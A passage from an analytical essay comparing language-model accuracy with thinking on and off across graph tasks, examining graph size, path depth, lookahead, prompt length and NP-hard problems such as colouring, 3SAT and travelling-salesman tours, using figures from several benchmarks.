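| Accuracy | Nodes, thinking off | Nodes, thinking on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 54 | 2.7 |
| 43% | 22 | 62 | 2.7 |
| 27% | 36 | 98 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 46 | 139 | 3.0 |

The 43% row needs no interpolation because the model scored 43% in both modes, at 16–30 nodes without thinking and at 51–80 nodes with it.

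With thinking on, Qwen3-32B could handle graphs with roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many nodes at the same accuracy, and this ratio hardly changed whether that accuracy was high or low. This is probably the simplest description of the data. It also explains why the gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks. As graphs get larger, accuracy drops sharply without thinking first, and only later with thinking.

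Threshold size is useful to someone who needs a certain accuracy and wants to know which graphs are small enough for the model to reach it. It is less useful to someone whose graphs all have 140 nodes, because the model is unreliable at that size with extended thinking on or off.

### Where the gap peaks

If the peak comes from ceiling and floor effects, it should appear on smaller graphs when the problems are harder or the model is weaker. The three groups of tasks allow a rough check. The table gives Qwen3-32B's gap in percentage points.

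| Nodes | Enumeration | Exploration | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 20 | 14 | 33 |
| 16–30 | 38 | 24 | 65 |
| 31–50 | 46 | 34 | 38 |
| 51–80 | 32 | 35 | 24 |
| 81–120 | 36 | 14 | 8 |
| 121–160 | 29 | 2 | 8 |

The greedy tasks were the hardest for the model without thinking, and their gap peaked earliest, at 65 points on graphs of 16 to 30 nodes (84% with thinking on, 19% with it off). At 31 to 50 nodes the non-thinking score was already down to 2%, so on larger graphs the gap shrank as the thinking score fell. The gap on search tasks peaked later, at 31 to 80 nodes, and was only 2 points at 121 to 160 nodes, where the scores were 9% and 7%. On enumeration tasks the gap was still 29 points on the largest graphs, because the model solved 42% of those problems with thinking on.

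Individual tasks differ even more than the groups do. The pattern also depends on the scoring rule, and on pass@8, which is easier, the average gap is largest at 51–80 nodes.

Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, provides another check, but only three of its node-count bands are usable. Its published scores for 31–50 nodes with thinking on are identical to those of Qwen3-32B in all eight columns. This is almost certainly a copying error, because otherwise the smaller model's score would fall only from 64% to 63% between the second and third bands and then to 27% in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for it above 80 nodes.

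| Nodes | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gap in points | Ratio of accuracies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 87% | 52% | 35 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 16–30 | 64% | 20% | 44 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 51–80 | 27% | 7% | 20 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Compared with the larger model, the gap is wider on the smallest graphs and narrower at 51–80 nodes, as we would expect if it peaked at fewer nodes. The odds ratio does not fall steadily here, so the downward trend is less certain than the Qwen3-32B results alone suggest. The threshold size is about 12 nodes without thinking. With thinking, linear interpolation across the missing band puts it at about 37, again about three times as large.

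In all three bands, Qwen3-8B with thinking on beat Qwen3-32B with it off, even though Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters.

The pattern is different for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B. The Thinking model's lead stays between 10 and 12 points in all four bands from 31 nodes upward, and the threshold sizes are about 123 nodes for Thinking and 95 for Instruct, a ratio of only 1.3. Because the two models were trained separately, these figures mix the effect of thinking with that of training. They therefore don't contradict the same-weights results, but the factor of 2.7 may not hold for every large model. The sizes in the Qwen3-32B table also apply only to that model. Problems became hard at about 50 nodes for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, but at well over 100 for the stronger Qwen3-235B Thinking model.

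### Newer comparisons from 2026

The most direct recent evidence comes from *MVGraph* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested six vision-language models on graphs averaging about 15 nodes and 34 edges. It showed the models the graphs as two to four separate pictures, each with part of the graph or one stage in its history. The models had to solve problems such as finding a maximum flow or a path that visits every node once.

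With thinking off, all six models scored between 2.6% and 6.4%. Thinking raised every score, but by very different amounts. Qwen3.8-Flash rose from 2.6% to 50.4%, while GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ovis2.5-9B reached only 7.4% and 7.8%.

Qwen3.8-Flash's gap of 48 points is more than twice the gap for Qwen3-32B on graphs of 8 to 15 nodes in GrAlgoBench. The number of nodes is similar, but the MVGraph problems also require the model to read several pictures and match their parts, so without thinking it can score near the minimum even on a small graph. These results show that the gap can still be very large in newer models. They don't show whether it rises and falls with the number of nodes, because Zhu and colleagues report the on/off comparison as one average per model.

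*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) varied the difficulty more systematically, but it compared more thinking with less, rather than thinking on with thinking off. Liu asked Gemini models to count structures in drawings of grid-shaped graphs. The correct count can vary widely even for the same graph. One drawing with 20 nodes has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 simple paths between two opposite corners. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low thinking setting, the odds of an exact answer fell by a factor of 2.38 with each tenfold increase in the correct count.

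Liu therefore defined a threshold by the size of the answer instead of the number of nodes. Ten times as many thinking tokens raised the answer size at which accuracy crosses 50% by a factor of about 1,000. This factor is not comparable to the 2.7 in GrAlgoBench, because spanning-tree counts grow roughly exponentially with the number of nodes. The largest answers in Liu's tests, on 100-node grids, reach about 10^37, which is about 10^31 times the count for the 20-node drawing. At that rate of growth over 80 nodes, a thousandfold larger count corresponds to only about eight more nodes.

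In both results, more thinking moves the point of failure to harder problems rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. A threshold is easier to compare across experiments than a gap in percentage points, provided that researchers also define size.

### What else grows with the graph

Graph size in GrAlgoBench can also be measured in edges, which increase 22-fold from the smallest band to the largest, while nodes increase 12-fold. In edges, the 50% thresholds are about 39 without thinking and 134 with it, a ratio of 3.4 instead of the 2.7 for nodes.

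The fall in density might suggest that the larger graphs are simpler for their size. But the average number of neighbours per node rises:

- smallest band: 2 × 18.5 edges / 11.6 nodes ≈ 3.2 neighbours
- largest band: 2 × 407.9 edges / 139.0 nodes ≈ 5.9 neighbours

Density falls even though nodes have more neighbours, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a model that looks up neighbours in a list, the number of neighbours probably matters more than density, and in the largest graphs the model has to find nearly twice as many per lookup.

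The larger graphs are also more often disconnected. Edge connectivity is the smallest number of edges whose removal would disconnect a graph, so it is 0 for a disconnected graph and at least 1 for a connected one. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.81 in the largest band, which means that at least 19% of those graphs are disconnected. This could make a diameter or distance question easier or harder, depending on which piece the relevant nodes are in.

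Researchers could better isolate the effect of node count by generating graphs with the same average number of neighbours at every size, then repeating the test with density fixed instead. They would need models from several families and more than 50 graphs per task, especially where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Text length would still grow with the graph, and GrAlgoBench's tests with longer node names suggest that length alone can lower accuracy.

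## Path depth, lookahead and text length

Thinking can help by very different amounts on graphs of similar size. On GrAlgoBench's graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, it added 13 percentage points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy. On another set of graphs with 144 nodes, it added about 90 points to a different model's accuracy on a question that sounds easier. The gain also depends on how many steps separate the nodes in question, how many wrong turns lie between them and how much text the model has to read.

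### Chains of equalities

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of equalities between variables, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. They call this the Equivalence Class Problem. It is a graph problem in which variables are nodes, equalities are edges, and two variables are equal if a path links them. The depth of a question is the number of edges on the shortest such path, so in this example a1 and a2 are at depth 1, and a1 and a3 are at depth 2.

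Zheng and colleagues used random graphs of n variables, in which each pair had an edge with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs. They varied n from 2 to 144 and p from 0 to 1, and asked yes-or-no questions about ten random pairs in each graph. For each n, they reported the peak error, the highest error rate at any value of p.

| Model | Peak error at 144 nodes |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | over 90% |
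| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 22% |

DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2 with both a thinking and a non-thinking mode, so the first two rows compare the same weights with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the error stayed at or below about 1% at every density, so the gap was at least 89 points at the density where the non-thinking mode did worst. The average gap over all densities would be smaller.

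In this experiment, the gap between thinking on and off kept growing up to the largest graphs. It did not shrink again, as it had in GrAlgoBench, because V3.2 with thinking on stayed close to 100% throughout.

Depth had an even sharper effect than the number of nodes. With thinking off, V3.2 got about 4% of questions wrong at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. R1's error rate was 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The depth results do not include V3.2 with thinking on, so these figures compare two different models.

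### Why the errors peak at different densities

The structure of a random graph changes at two values of the edge probability p. Below 1/n, which is 0.007 for 144 nodes, the graph consists of small fragments. Just above it, one large component starts to form. Near ln n/(n−1), or 0.035, the last isolated nodes join that component and the whole graph becomes connected. V3.2 without thinking did worst near the second value, and R1 did worst closer to the first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models fail because of the problem's "chaos", while reasoning models have trouble with the length of the chain.

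Their explanation for R1 is convincing. Just above 1/n, the large component has few shortcuts, so paths are long, and each further edge tends to shorten them. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, use a standard approximation for the average path length in such graphs:

average length ≈ (ln n − 0.577) / ln(pn) + 1/2

For 144 nodes, this gives a path length of about 6.8 edges at p = 0.014 and 3.2 at p = 0.035, though the formula breaks down when p is close to 1/n. Text length changes in the opposite direction. A graph with 144 nodes has about 72 edges at the first critical density and 360 at the second, so R1 did worst on some of the shortest prompts, which neither the number of nodes nor the amount of text can explain.

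The explanation for V3.2 is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues describe its 85% error at depth 3 as near random, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 50%. Only connected pairs have a depth, so the right answer to all of these questions was "yes", and V3.2 answered "no" to most of them.

Suppose a model says yes only if the exact pair appears in the list. It then gets every connected pair wrong unless the two nodes share an edge:

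error = share of pairs that are connected − p

The table applies this rule to graphs of 144 nodes. The shares of connected pairs are approximate values from random graph theory.

| p | Average number of edges | Connected pairs | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 72 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.014 | 144 | 63% | 62% |
| 0.021 | 216 | 88% | 86% |
| 0.035 | 360 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1,030 | 100% | 90% |
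| 0.5 | 5,148 | 100% | 50% |

The rule's error peaks at about 95% near p = 0.04, close to V3.2's peak in both height and position. A habit of answering "no" would therefore produce this pattern even if graphs of that density were not especially hard. In very sparse graphs, the same habit could be mistaken for skill because "no" is nearly always right. V3.2 does not follow the rule exactly, since it answered about 42% of the depth-2 questions correctly.

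The habit also inflates the gap. With equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, the rule would have scored about 50%, and the gap would have been about 50 points instead of 90. A yes-or-no test should therefore report errors on connected and unconnected pairs separately.

### What the models could write

Zheng and colleagues class both Gemini 3 Flash and V3.2 without thinking as non-reasoning models. Gemini did much better, but it may have been thinking. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, the model thinks at the "high" level unless the user chooses another, and Zheng and colleagues do not report which level they used. They also set the temperature to 0.01, while Google strongly recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. Gemini's 22% could come from a thinking model at an unsuitable temperature, so it is weak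 evidence about what models can do without thinking.

With thinking off, V3.2 may also have left reasoning out of its answers, because the prompt required a yes or no. Lei and colleagues found that models with thinking off showed explicit reasoning in only 5% of their responses to yes-or-no questions. If V3.2 usually replied with one word, the 90-point gap measures the effect of all written reasoning, unlike the gaps in GrAlgoBench. Zheng and colleagues do not report response lengths, which would show whether it did.

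Some models can do little without writing anything down, even on a simpler task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of many words. The prompt named several words and the model had to add their numbers, so it had nothing to plan. When it had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four words at least 80% of the time. R1 managed more than 100. Models without a thinking mode also managed many more words when the prompt let them work step by step in the answer.

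Zheng and colleagues tried several other prompts on V3.2 with thinking off. The standard prompt cast the model as a mathematician and defined the rules of equality, and removing either part made no clear difference. Adding worked examples such as "a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, so a1 = a3" helped little if at all. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failure is architectural, but the same network had a peak error of about 1% with thinking on, so the limit applies to answering without thinking rather than to the model as a whole.

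V3.2 did make fewer errors when the prompt described the task as finding connected components in a graph. The graph wording may have pointed the model to a familiar algorithm, or it may just have made the model write more before answering.

### If every step can fail

Longer chains give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure makes the answer wrong. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − e, and all d steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^d, so:

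error = 1 − (1 − e)^d

When the total error is small, this is close to d × e, so twice as many steps give about twice the error. The model also predicts how long a chain can get before accuracy falls to a given level s:

d = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

With an error rate of 1% per step, accuracy falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and with 0.5%, after about 138. If thinking divides the error per step by some factor, it multiplies the number of steps a model can manage at any given accuracy by about the same factor. This resembles the GrAlgoBench results, where thinking raised the manageable graph size by roughly the same factor at every accuracy level. The match is only suggestive, because the number of steps in those tasks may not grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

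R1's errors on the equality task do not fit a constant error rate per step. At that rate, an error of 0.04% at depth 3 implies about 0.013% per step. The second column below shows the errors this predicts for longer chains. The third column instead assumes that the error grows by a factor of 2.1 with each step, which matches the two reported values.

| Depth | Independent steps | Constant growth factor | Reported for R1 |
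|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.08% | |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.18% | |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.37% | |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.78% | 0.78% |

The reported error at depth 7 is more than eight times what it would be if each step failed independently. Zheng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and attribute it to errors that multiply along the chain. But at these low rates, independent errors would make the total grow almost linearly with depth, so something else must make long chains harder.

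One possible reason the error rises faster than the number of steps is that pairs farther apart tend to have fewer alternative routes. Pairs seven steps apart occur mainly in sparse graphs, where there is often only one path between them. Many pairs three steps apart are in denser graphs with several paths, so a model can overlook an edge and still find the right answer. The error would then rise faster than the number of steps even if the model overlooked edges at a constant rate.

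The figures are also uncertain. An error rate of 0.04% is one wrong answer in 2,500, so a few more or fewer mistakes would change the growth factor. R1's peak error of 3.4% is hard to reconcile with errors below 1% at every reported depth. Longer paths and unconnected pairs might account for the difference. The peak may also be overstated, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

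Other experiments give more direct evidence that the error rate per step is not constant. In another version of the dictionary task, Sinha and colleagues gave the models one word per turn and asked for the running total, without thinking. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

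To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the earlier answers in the conversation with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for larger models. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Thinking therefore seems to stop one mistake from leading to others, at least between turns. The test does not show whether the same is true within a single reasoning passage, where an early mistake stays in view and where R1 made its errors on the equality task.

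Steps can also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. If hard steps were spread evenly along all chains, total error would still grow roughly in line with length. It would grow faster only if long chains had a larger share of hard steps, so uneven difficulty alone would not explain R1's results.

Neither column of the table can be extrapolated very far. At a growth factor of 2.1, R1 would get half of its answers wrong by about depth 13. If the steps were independent, it would not reach that error rate until about depth 5,200. Tests on much longer paths show that the true limit is between these depths.

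### Lookahead

Depth can overstate how hard it is to choose the next step. If a start node has only one outgoing edge, the first step is obvious even when the target is 500 edges away. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore used lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search a solver needs to determine which edge to take from the start node.

One of their examples has five directed edges: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The task is to get from node 5 to node 6. The first round of search finds nodes 4 and 3, and either could be the right first step. The second round finds node 1 through node 4 and node 6 through node 3, which shows that node 3 is correct, so the lookahead is 2. Star graphs make lookahead easy to control because they consist of several equally long paths from one central node. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses them to study whether models can learn to plan ahead without writing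 down any steps.

Many older benchmarks have large graphs but short paths. The hard section of NLGraph, a widely used set of graph questions, has graphs of at least 26 nodes. They are so dense, with at least 30% of possible edges present, that the average path is no longer than:

(ln 26 − 0.577) / ln(0.3 × 26) + 1/2 ≈ 1.8 edges

R1 found a correct path in 96% of these graphs, and the related model V3 did so in 79%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored 99%, and GPT-4o scored 75%. Scores this high are weak evidence of how the models would perform on long searches.

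Rameshkumar and colleagues then built a harder set, the Deep Reasoning Dataset. Its lookaheads range from 2 to 800, and the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing branches. Each combination of lookahead and branch count has ten graphs. A path always exists, and the model has to write it out in full.

Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly as lookahead increased, and eventually reached zero or close to it. V3 and GPT-4o failed first. R1 and o3-mini dropped at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or at smaller ones when there were more branches. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of the others. As with the number of nodes, thinking let models solve harder problems before they failed, and the gap between models with and without thinking closed once both had failed.

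These results also rule out both extrapolations for R1, which still found paths at lookaheads far above 13 and failed long before 5,200. The abrupt drop in accuracy is further evidence against independent steps. If the steps were independent, accuracy would decline much more gradually, needing about 22 times as many steps to fall from 90% to 10%. Both studies used the same version of R1, but one required a yes-or-no answer and the other a complete path.

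R1 and V3 are related models with different training, and the prompt may also have put V3 at a disadvantage. The prompt required every model to start its answer with "yes" or "no". R1 could search in its thinking passage first, but V3 had to answer before writing anything else. V3 could still search afterwards and often wrote at length, sometimes until it ran out of tokens.

Lookahead is also partly tied to the number of nodes, because each branch has to be about as long as the correct path, or a model could rule it out early. A graph with B branches and a lookahead of L therefore needs at least B × L + 1 nodes. At a lookahead of 100, that is 201 nodes with two branches and 1,601 with sixteen. The models may have failed sooner with more branches because there were more wrong turns, or because the list of edges was eight times as long.

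### Chains without wrong turns

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains in which each node leads only to the next, so there are no wrong turns. The chains had depths from 2 to 1,536 and a lookahead of 1, so the model only had to keep finding the next edge. All the models did much better on these chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped quickly on long chains.

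They then listed the edges in the order of the path instead of shuffling them, and every model became nearly perfect. This is the most informative comparison in the study because it changed only the order of the edges and kept the number of nodes, the depth and the amount of text the same. When the list is ordered, the next edge is always the next item, so the model can almost copy the answer instead of searching the whole text for each edge. Much of the difficulty of long paths therefore seems to come from having to find the right edge repeatedly.

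R1's reasoning supports this. The researchers read 20 passages in which it wrongly concluded that no path existed, all for graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15, it overlooked an edge partway along, and in 5 it overlooked one of the edges from the start node. It usually reasoned correctly after that, but along the wrong branch. In another 20 cases it gave an incorrect path, and in 16 of those it invented an edge.

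R1's accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32 when the same graphs were written as sentences, compared with 100 to 200 when they were written as lists of edges. Each edge became a statement such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and the model had to name only the next step of a proof. Longer text is one possible reason for the earlier collapse, but the wording and the question also changed.

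On the hardest proofs, accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what random guessing would give. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy while writing fewer than ten tokens on average. A test like this could make thinking look useless or even harmful on hard problems, even though the model without it is only guessing.

Such long searches are rare in practice. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead between pairs of nodes in large real networks, including a knowledge graph based on Wikidata, where a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. Mathematical proofs are more demanding. The researchers treat the number of lines in a proof as a rough equivalent of lookahead. In the NaturalProofs collection, half the proofs had more than about 16 lines and a quarter more than about 32.

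### The same graph in more words

The text can also get longer while the graph stays the same. On the equality task, Zheng and colleagues asked R1 either one question per graph or several in a row. R1 made more errors with five questions than with one, and still more with ten, although the graphs were no harder. Extra text was not the only cause of errors, because on 200-node graphs R1's error rate exceeded 10% at some densities even with a single question.

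Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of text length more directly in GrAlgoBench. They made 50 graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges for each of three tasks: finding the maximum-weight triangle, counting the nodes within k edges, and finding the maximum k-core. They then lengthened the node names, which did not change the correct answers but increased the average prompt from 4,000 tokens to 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000.

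Accuracy still fell steeply. On the triangle task, R1's pass@k dropped from 100% with the shortest names to 22% with the longest, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 68% to 10%. At 64,000 tokens, R1 failed on all four attempts for 78% of the graphs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle long contexts poorly, and that some of the decline on larger graphs is due to text length rather than graph structure.

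But longer names also make the reasoning longer. A prompt that lists 80 nodes once and names both ends of 200 edges contains 480 names. Each name averages roughly 130 tokens in a 64,000-token prompt, compared with about 8 in a 4,000-token prompt. The benchmark's limit of 32,768 tokens has room for only about 250 of the longest names, but the edge list contains 400, so a model could not copy it out even once without inventing abbreviations and keeping track of them. The experiment therefore gives the model more text to read and less room to work in.

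Its results also cannot show how text length affects the gap, because all five models tested were reasoning models with thinking on. A model with thinking off would read the same long prompt but would probably write fewer of the names, so it would be less likely to run out of room. The gap could therefore shrink as the names get longer, even though the graph is no harder.

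## NP-hard problems such as colouring, cliques and tours

NP-hardness is a property of a whole problem, such as finding the largest clique, unlike node count, depth and text length, which describe a particular graph. GrAlgoBench gives little evidence that thinking matters most on NP-hard problems. The gap between thinking on and off varies a lot from task to task, but it does not follow the tasks' complexity classes.

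### Nine tasks with thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues report results for each task at two graph sizes. The table gives Qwen3-32B's cons@8 scores on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, with gaps in percentage points. The tasks are ordered roughly by the speed of their standard algorithms, fastest first. Only the last, maximum clique, is NP-hard.

| Task | How the computation grows | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gap | Gap at 51–80 nodes |
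|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | nodes + edges | 76% | 36% | 40 | 17 |
| Path sum | nodes | 98% | 58% | 40 | 70 |
| Distance-k | nodes + edges | 66% | 32% | 34 | 20 |
| Maximum k-core | nodes + edges | 46% | 2% | 44 | 3 |
| Minimum spanning tree | edges × log(nodes) | 30% | 3% | 27 | 14 |
| Diameter | nodes × (nodes + edges) | 48% | 20% | 28 | 0 |
| Distance threshold | nodes × edges × log(nodes) | 56% | 2% | 54 | 30 |
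| Maximum-weight triangle | nodes³ | 80% | 44% | 36 | 46 |
| Maximum clique | exponential in nodes | 76% | 20% | 56 | 50 |

The clique task has the widest gap on the smaller graphs, but only by 2 points over distance threshold, which has a polynomial-time algorithm. With about 50 graphs per task, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so a 2-point lead is not meaningful. On the larger graphs, path sum has the widest gap, and it is one of the computationally easiest problems in the benchmark.

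Which task has the widest gap depends on the scoring rule. On pass@8, at 31 to 50 nodes, it is minimum spanning tree (50 points), followed by maximum k-core (48) and maximum clique (44). On the odds scale, maximum clique ranks fifth. Thinking multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 13 on maximum clique, about 35 on path sums and about 60 on distance threshold. The last figure is very rough because the model solved only one distance threshold graph in 50 without thinking.

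The clique gap is still wider than the average gap for the eight polynomial-time tasks, which is 38 points on the smaller graphs and 25 on the larger ones. NP-hardness may explain the difference, but with only one NP-hard task, we cannot separate its effect from that of the task's other features, such as its Wikipedia graphs and small whole-number answers.

Zhang and colleagues sort the tasks into three levels of computational difficulty, with three tasks in each. From easy to hard, the average gaps are 41, 32 and 46 points on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, and 30, 27 and 27 points on graphs of 51 to 80 nodes. The gap doesn't rise steadily with difficulty at either size. Their appendix gives a polynomial-time method for distance threshold, which finds the shortest paths from each node in turn and counts how many other nodes lie within the threshold. One passage nevertheless calls the task NP-hard.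 If it were, NP-hard problems would have the two widest gaps on the smaller graphs.

The gaps between accuracy with and without thinking make more sense if each task has its own threshold size. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved almost half of the k-core problems at 31 to 50 nodes but hardly any at 51 to 80, so the gap closed. On path sums, the model was right 58% of the time without thinking on the smaller graphs, which left limited room for improvement. On the larger graphs, accuracy fell to 7% without thinking but only to 77% with it. Which task benefits most from thinking therefore depends on the size of the graph.

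### Worst-case and typical difficulty

NP-hardness is about the worst case. It gives us reason to doubt that a model writing a polynomial number of steps could solve every clique problem, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to find the largest clique in one ordinary graph of 40 nodes.

GrAlgoBench's graphs of 31 to 50 nodes have an average density of 0.12. In a random graph with 40 nodes and that density, we would expect about:

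- 780 pairs × 0.12 ≈ 94 edges
- 9,880 groups of three × 0.12³ ≈ 17 triangles
- 91,390 groups of four × 0.12⁶ ≈ 0.3 cliques of four nodes

A solver can list the triangles, check whether any fourth node is joined to all three corners of one, and usually stop there. The Wikipedia graphs probably contain more triangles and some larger cliques, because real networks are more clustered than random graphs and the figure of 0.12 is an average over all nine tasks, but the list of candidates should still be short.

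One of the benchmark's example prompts is even easier than that. It has 12 Wikipedia articles and 17 links, and the article "Cool Center" is linked to all 11 others. The largest clique therefore consists of "Cool Center" and the largest clique among the rest. Only six links remain between those 11 articles, and no three of them are all linked to one another, so their largest clique has two articles and the answer is 3.

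Even the worst-case growth rate for cliques, about 1.1996^n steps for n nodes, is not alarming at this size. For comparison, checking every group of three nodes for the heaviest triangle takes about n³ steps:

- at 40 nodes: 1.1996^40 ≈ 1,450 and 40³ = 64,000
- at 70 nodes: both are about 340,000
- at 140 nodes: 1.1996^140 ≈ 100 billion and 140³ ≈ 2.7 million

These formulas show that exponential growth need not make a problem slow at the sizes in the table. They omit constant factors, so they do not prove that cliques are quicker to find than triangles in small graphs.

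A minimum spanning tree, by contrast, is easy to find in principle but requires many accurate steps. For 40 nodes, the model has to choose 39 edges without closing a loop, then add up their weights. One wrong choice will usually change the total. On the clique task, a model can overlook several triangles and still give the right size if it finds another clique as large. This probably helps explain why Qwen3-32B did so much better on cliques.

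### Colouring graphs of four to eight nodes

A graph colouring gives each node one of k colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. With two colours, breadth-first search can decide whether a colouring exists by alternating colours at each step. With three or more, the decision problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

*Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, February 2025) was one of the first studies to test reasoning models on colouring. It compared four conventional models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) with two reasoning models (o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1), but did not compare the same model with thinking on and off.

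The graphs had 4 to 8 nodes and the models could use 2 to 4 colours. Even the largest problems had only 4^8 = 65,536 possible colourings, which a computer can check almost instantly. To measure how hard a colouring was to find, Heyman and Zylberberg ran a greedy program 10,000 times on each graph. It coloured one node at a time with the first colour not used by a neighbour, and failed if none was left. The share of successful runs is the graph's greedy score.

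The program can fail with two colours even on five nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4–5. Suppose it colours node 2 red and node 1 blue, then jumps to node 5 and colours it red. Node 4 must then be blue. Node 3 is next to a red node and a blue one, so no colour is left for it, although alternating the colours from node 1 to node 5 would have worked. A solver has to notice the conflict and undo an earlier choice.

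On graphs with eight nodes, four colours and a greedy score below 0.9, every conventional model was wrong more than 60% of the time, however the problem was worded. Both reasoning models were wrong less than 20% of the time on every type of problem. The reasoning models were tested on only two of the four wordings, and not on the graphs with the fewest and most edges, but the difference was also large on the problems that all six models attempted, so these omissions do not explain it.

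Problems that required more backtracking were still harder for the reasoning models. As the greedy score fell from the range 0.5–0.9 to below 0.5, R1's error rate rose from about 3% to 10.5% and o1-mini's from about 4.5% to 16%. The conventional models' error rates rose much less proportionally. Heyman and Zylberberg infer that reasoning models have improved less at exploring alternatives than at working through steps in order. I am not fully convinced, because an error rate already above 60% cannot triple, while R1's could more than triple and still be far lower.

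No model was perfect even on graphs with four nodes and two colours. R1 got 2 of 315 answers wrong when the problem was about a graph, and 1 of 315 when it was about friends choosing shirts for a party.

The wording of the problem affected all six models, but not always in the same way. In the version about friends, Llama and Claude were worse than usual at finding colourings but better at recognising when none existed. Both reasoning models generally made more errors in that version than in the mathematical one. Telling a model to colour the graph, rather than asking whether it was possible, tended to cause more errors on impossible problems. Some mistakes could come from misreading the graph, since a single invented edge can make a colourable graph seem impossible to colour.

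The study cannot separate the effect of complexity class from that of problem size, because the two-colour problems all had 4 or 5 nodes and the NP-complete ones had 6 to 8.

### Satisfiability and the travelling salesman

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, varied the difficulty within two NP-hard problems and compared four conventional models with five reasoning models. Switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking would have allowed a comparison using the same weights, but the study tested the model only as a reasoning model. The conventional models were limited to 4,096 tokens, while three of the reasoning models had limits of 32,768 or 65,536, so some of the difference in results may come from the higher token limits rather than from training.

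The first problem, 3SAT, asks for values of true or false that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables, some of them negated, and at least one of the three statements must hold. "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" is a clause, and it rules out one in eight combinations of values for x, y and z. With n variables and m random clauses, the expected number of solutions is therefore:

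2^n × (7/8)^m

For 15 variables, the largest size in the study, this gives:

| Clauses per variable | Clauses | Expected solutions | Typical difficulty for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | 32 | about 460 | easy: many solutions |
| 4.26 | 64 | about 6 | hard |
| 8.52 | 128 | about 0.001 | easy: contradictions appear quickly |

All three rows are for the same NP-hard problem with the same number of variables. The hardest random cases lie near 4.26 clauses per variable, where it is not obvious whether a solution exists. Balachandran and colleagues used these three ratios and added a fourth group of cases with exactly one solution each, which was the hardest for the models.

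The reasoning models scored between 62% and 96% on 3SAT overall, and the conventional models between 13% and 25%. The reasoning models did better in all four groups. But even their accuracy fell considerably on the hard problems once there were more than 10 variables.

How hard a problem is for an algorithm imperfectly predicted how hard it was for a model. The conventional models did worse on problems with too many clauses than on those with few, although both are easy for a good algorithm. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that these models often proposed values even when no solution existed.

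The second problem was the travelling salesman problem. *NPG-Muse* (2025), which uses it to train reasoning models, defines it as finding the shortest cycle that visits every node once and returns to the start. In Balachandran and colleagues' version, every pair of nodes shares an edge, so any order of the nodes gives a tour. The number of different tours is (n − 1)!/2:

- 6 nodes: 60 tours
- 10 nodes: 181,440 tours
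- 13 nodes: about 240 million tours

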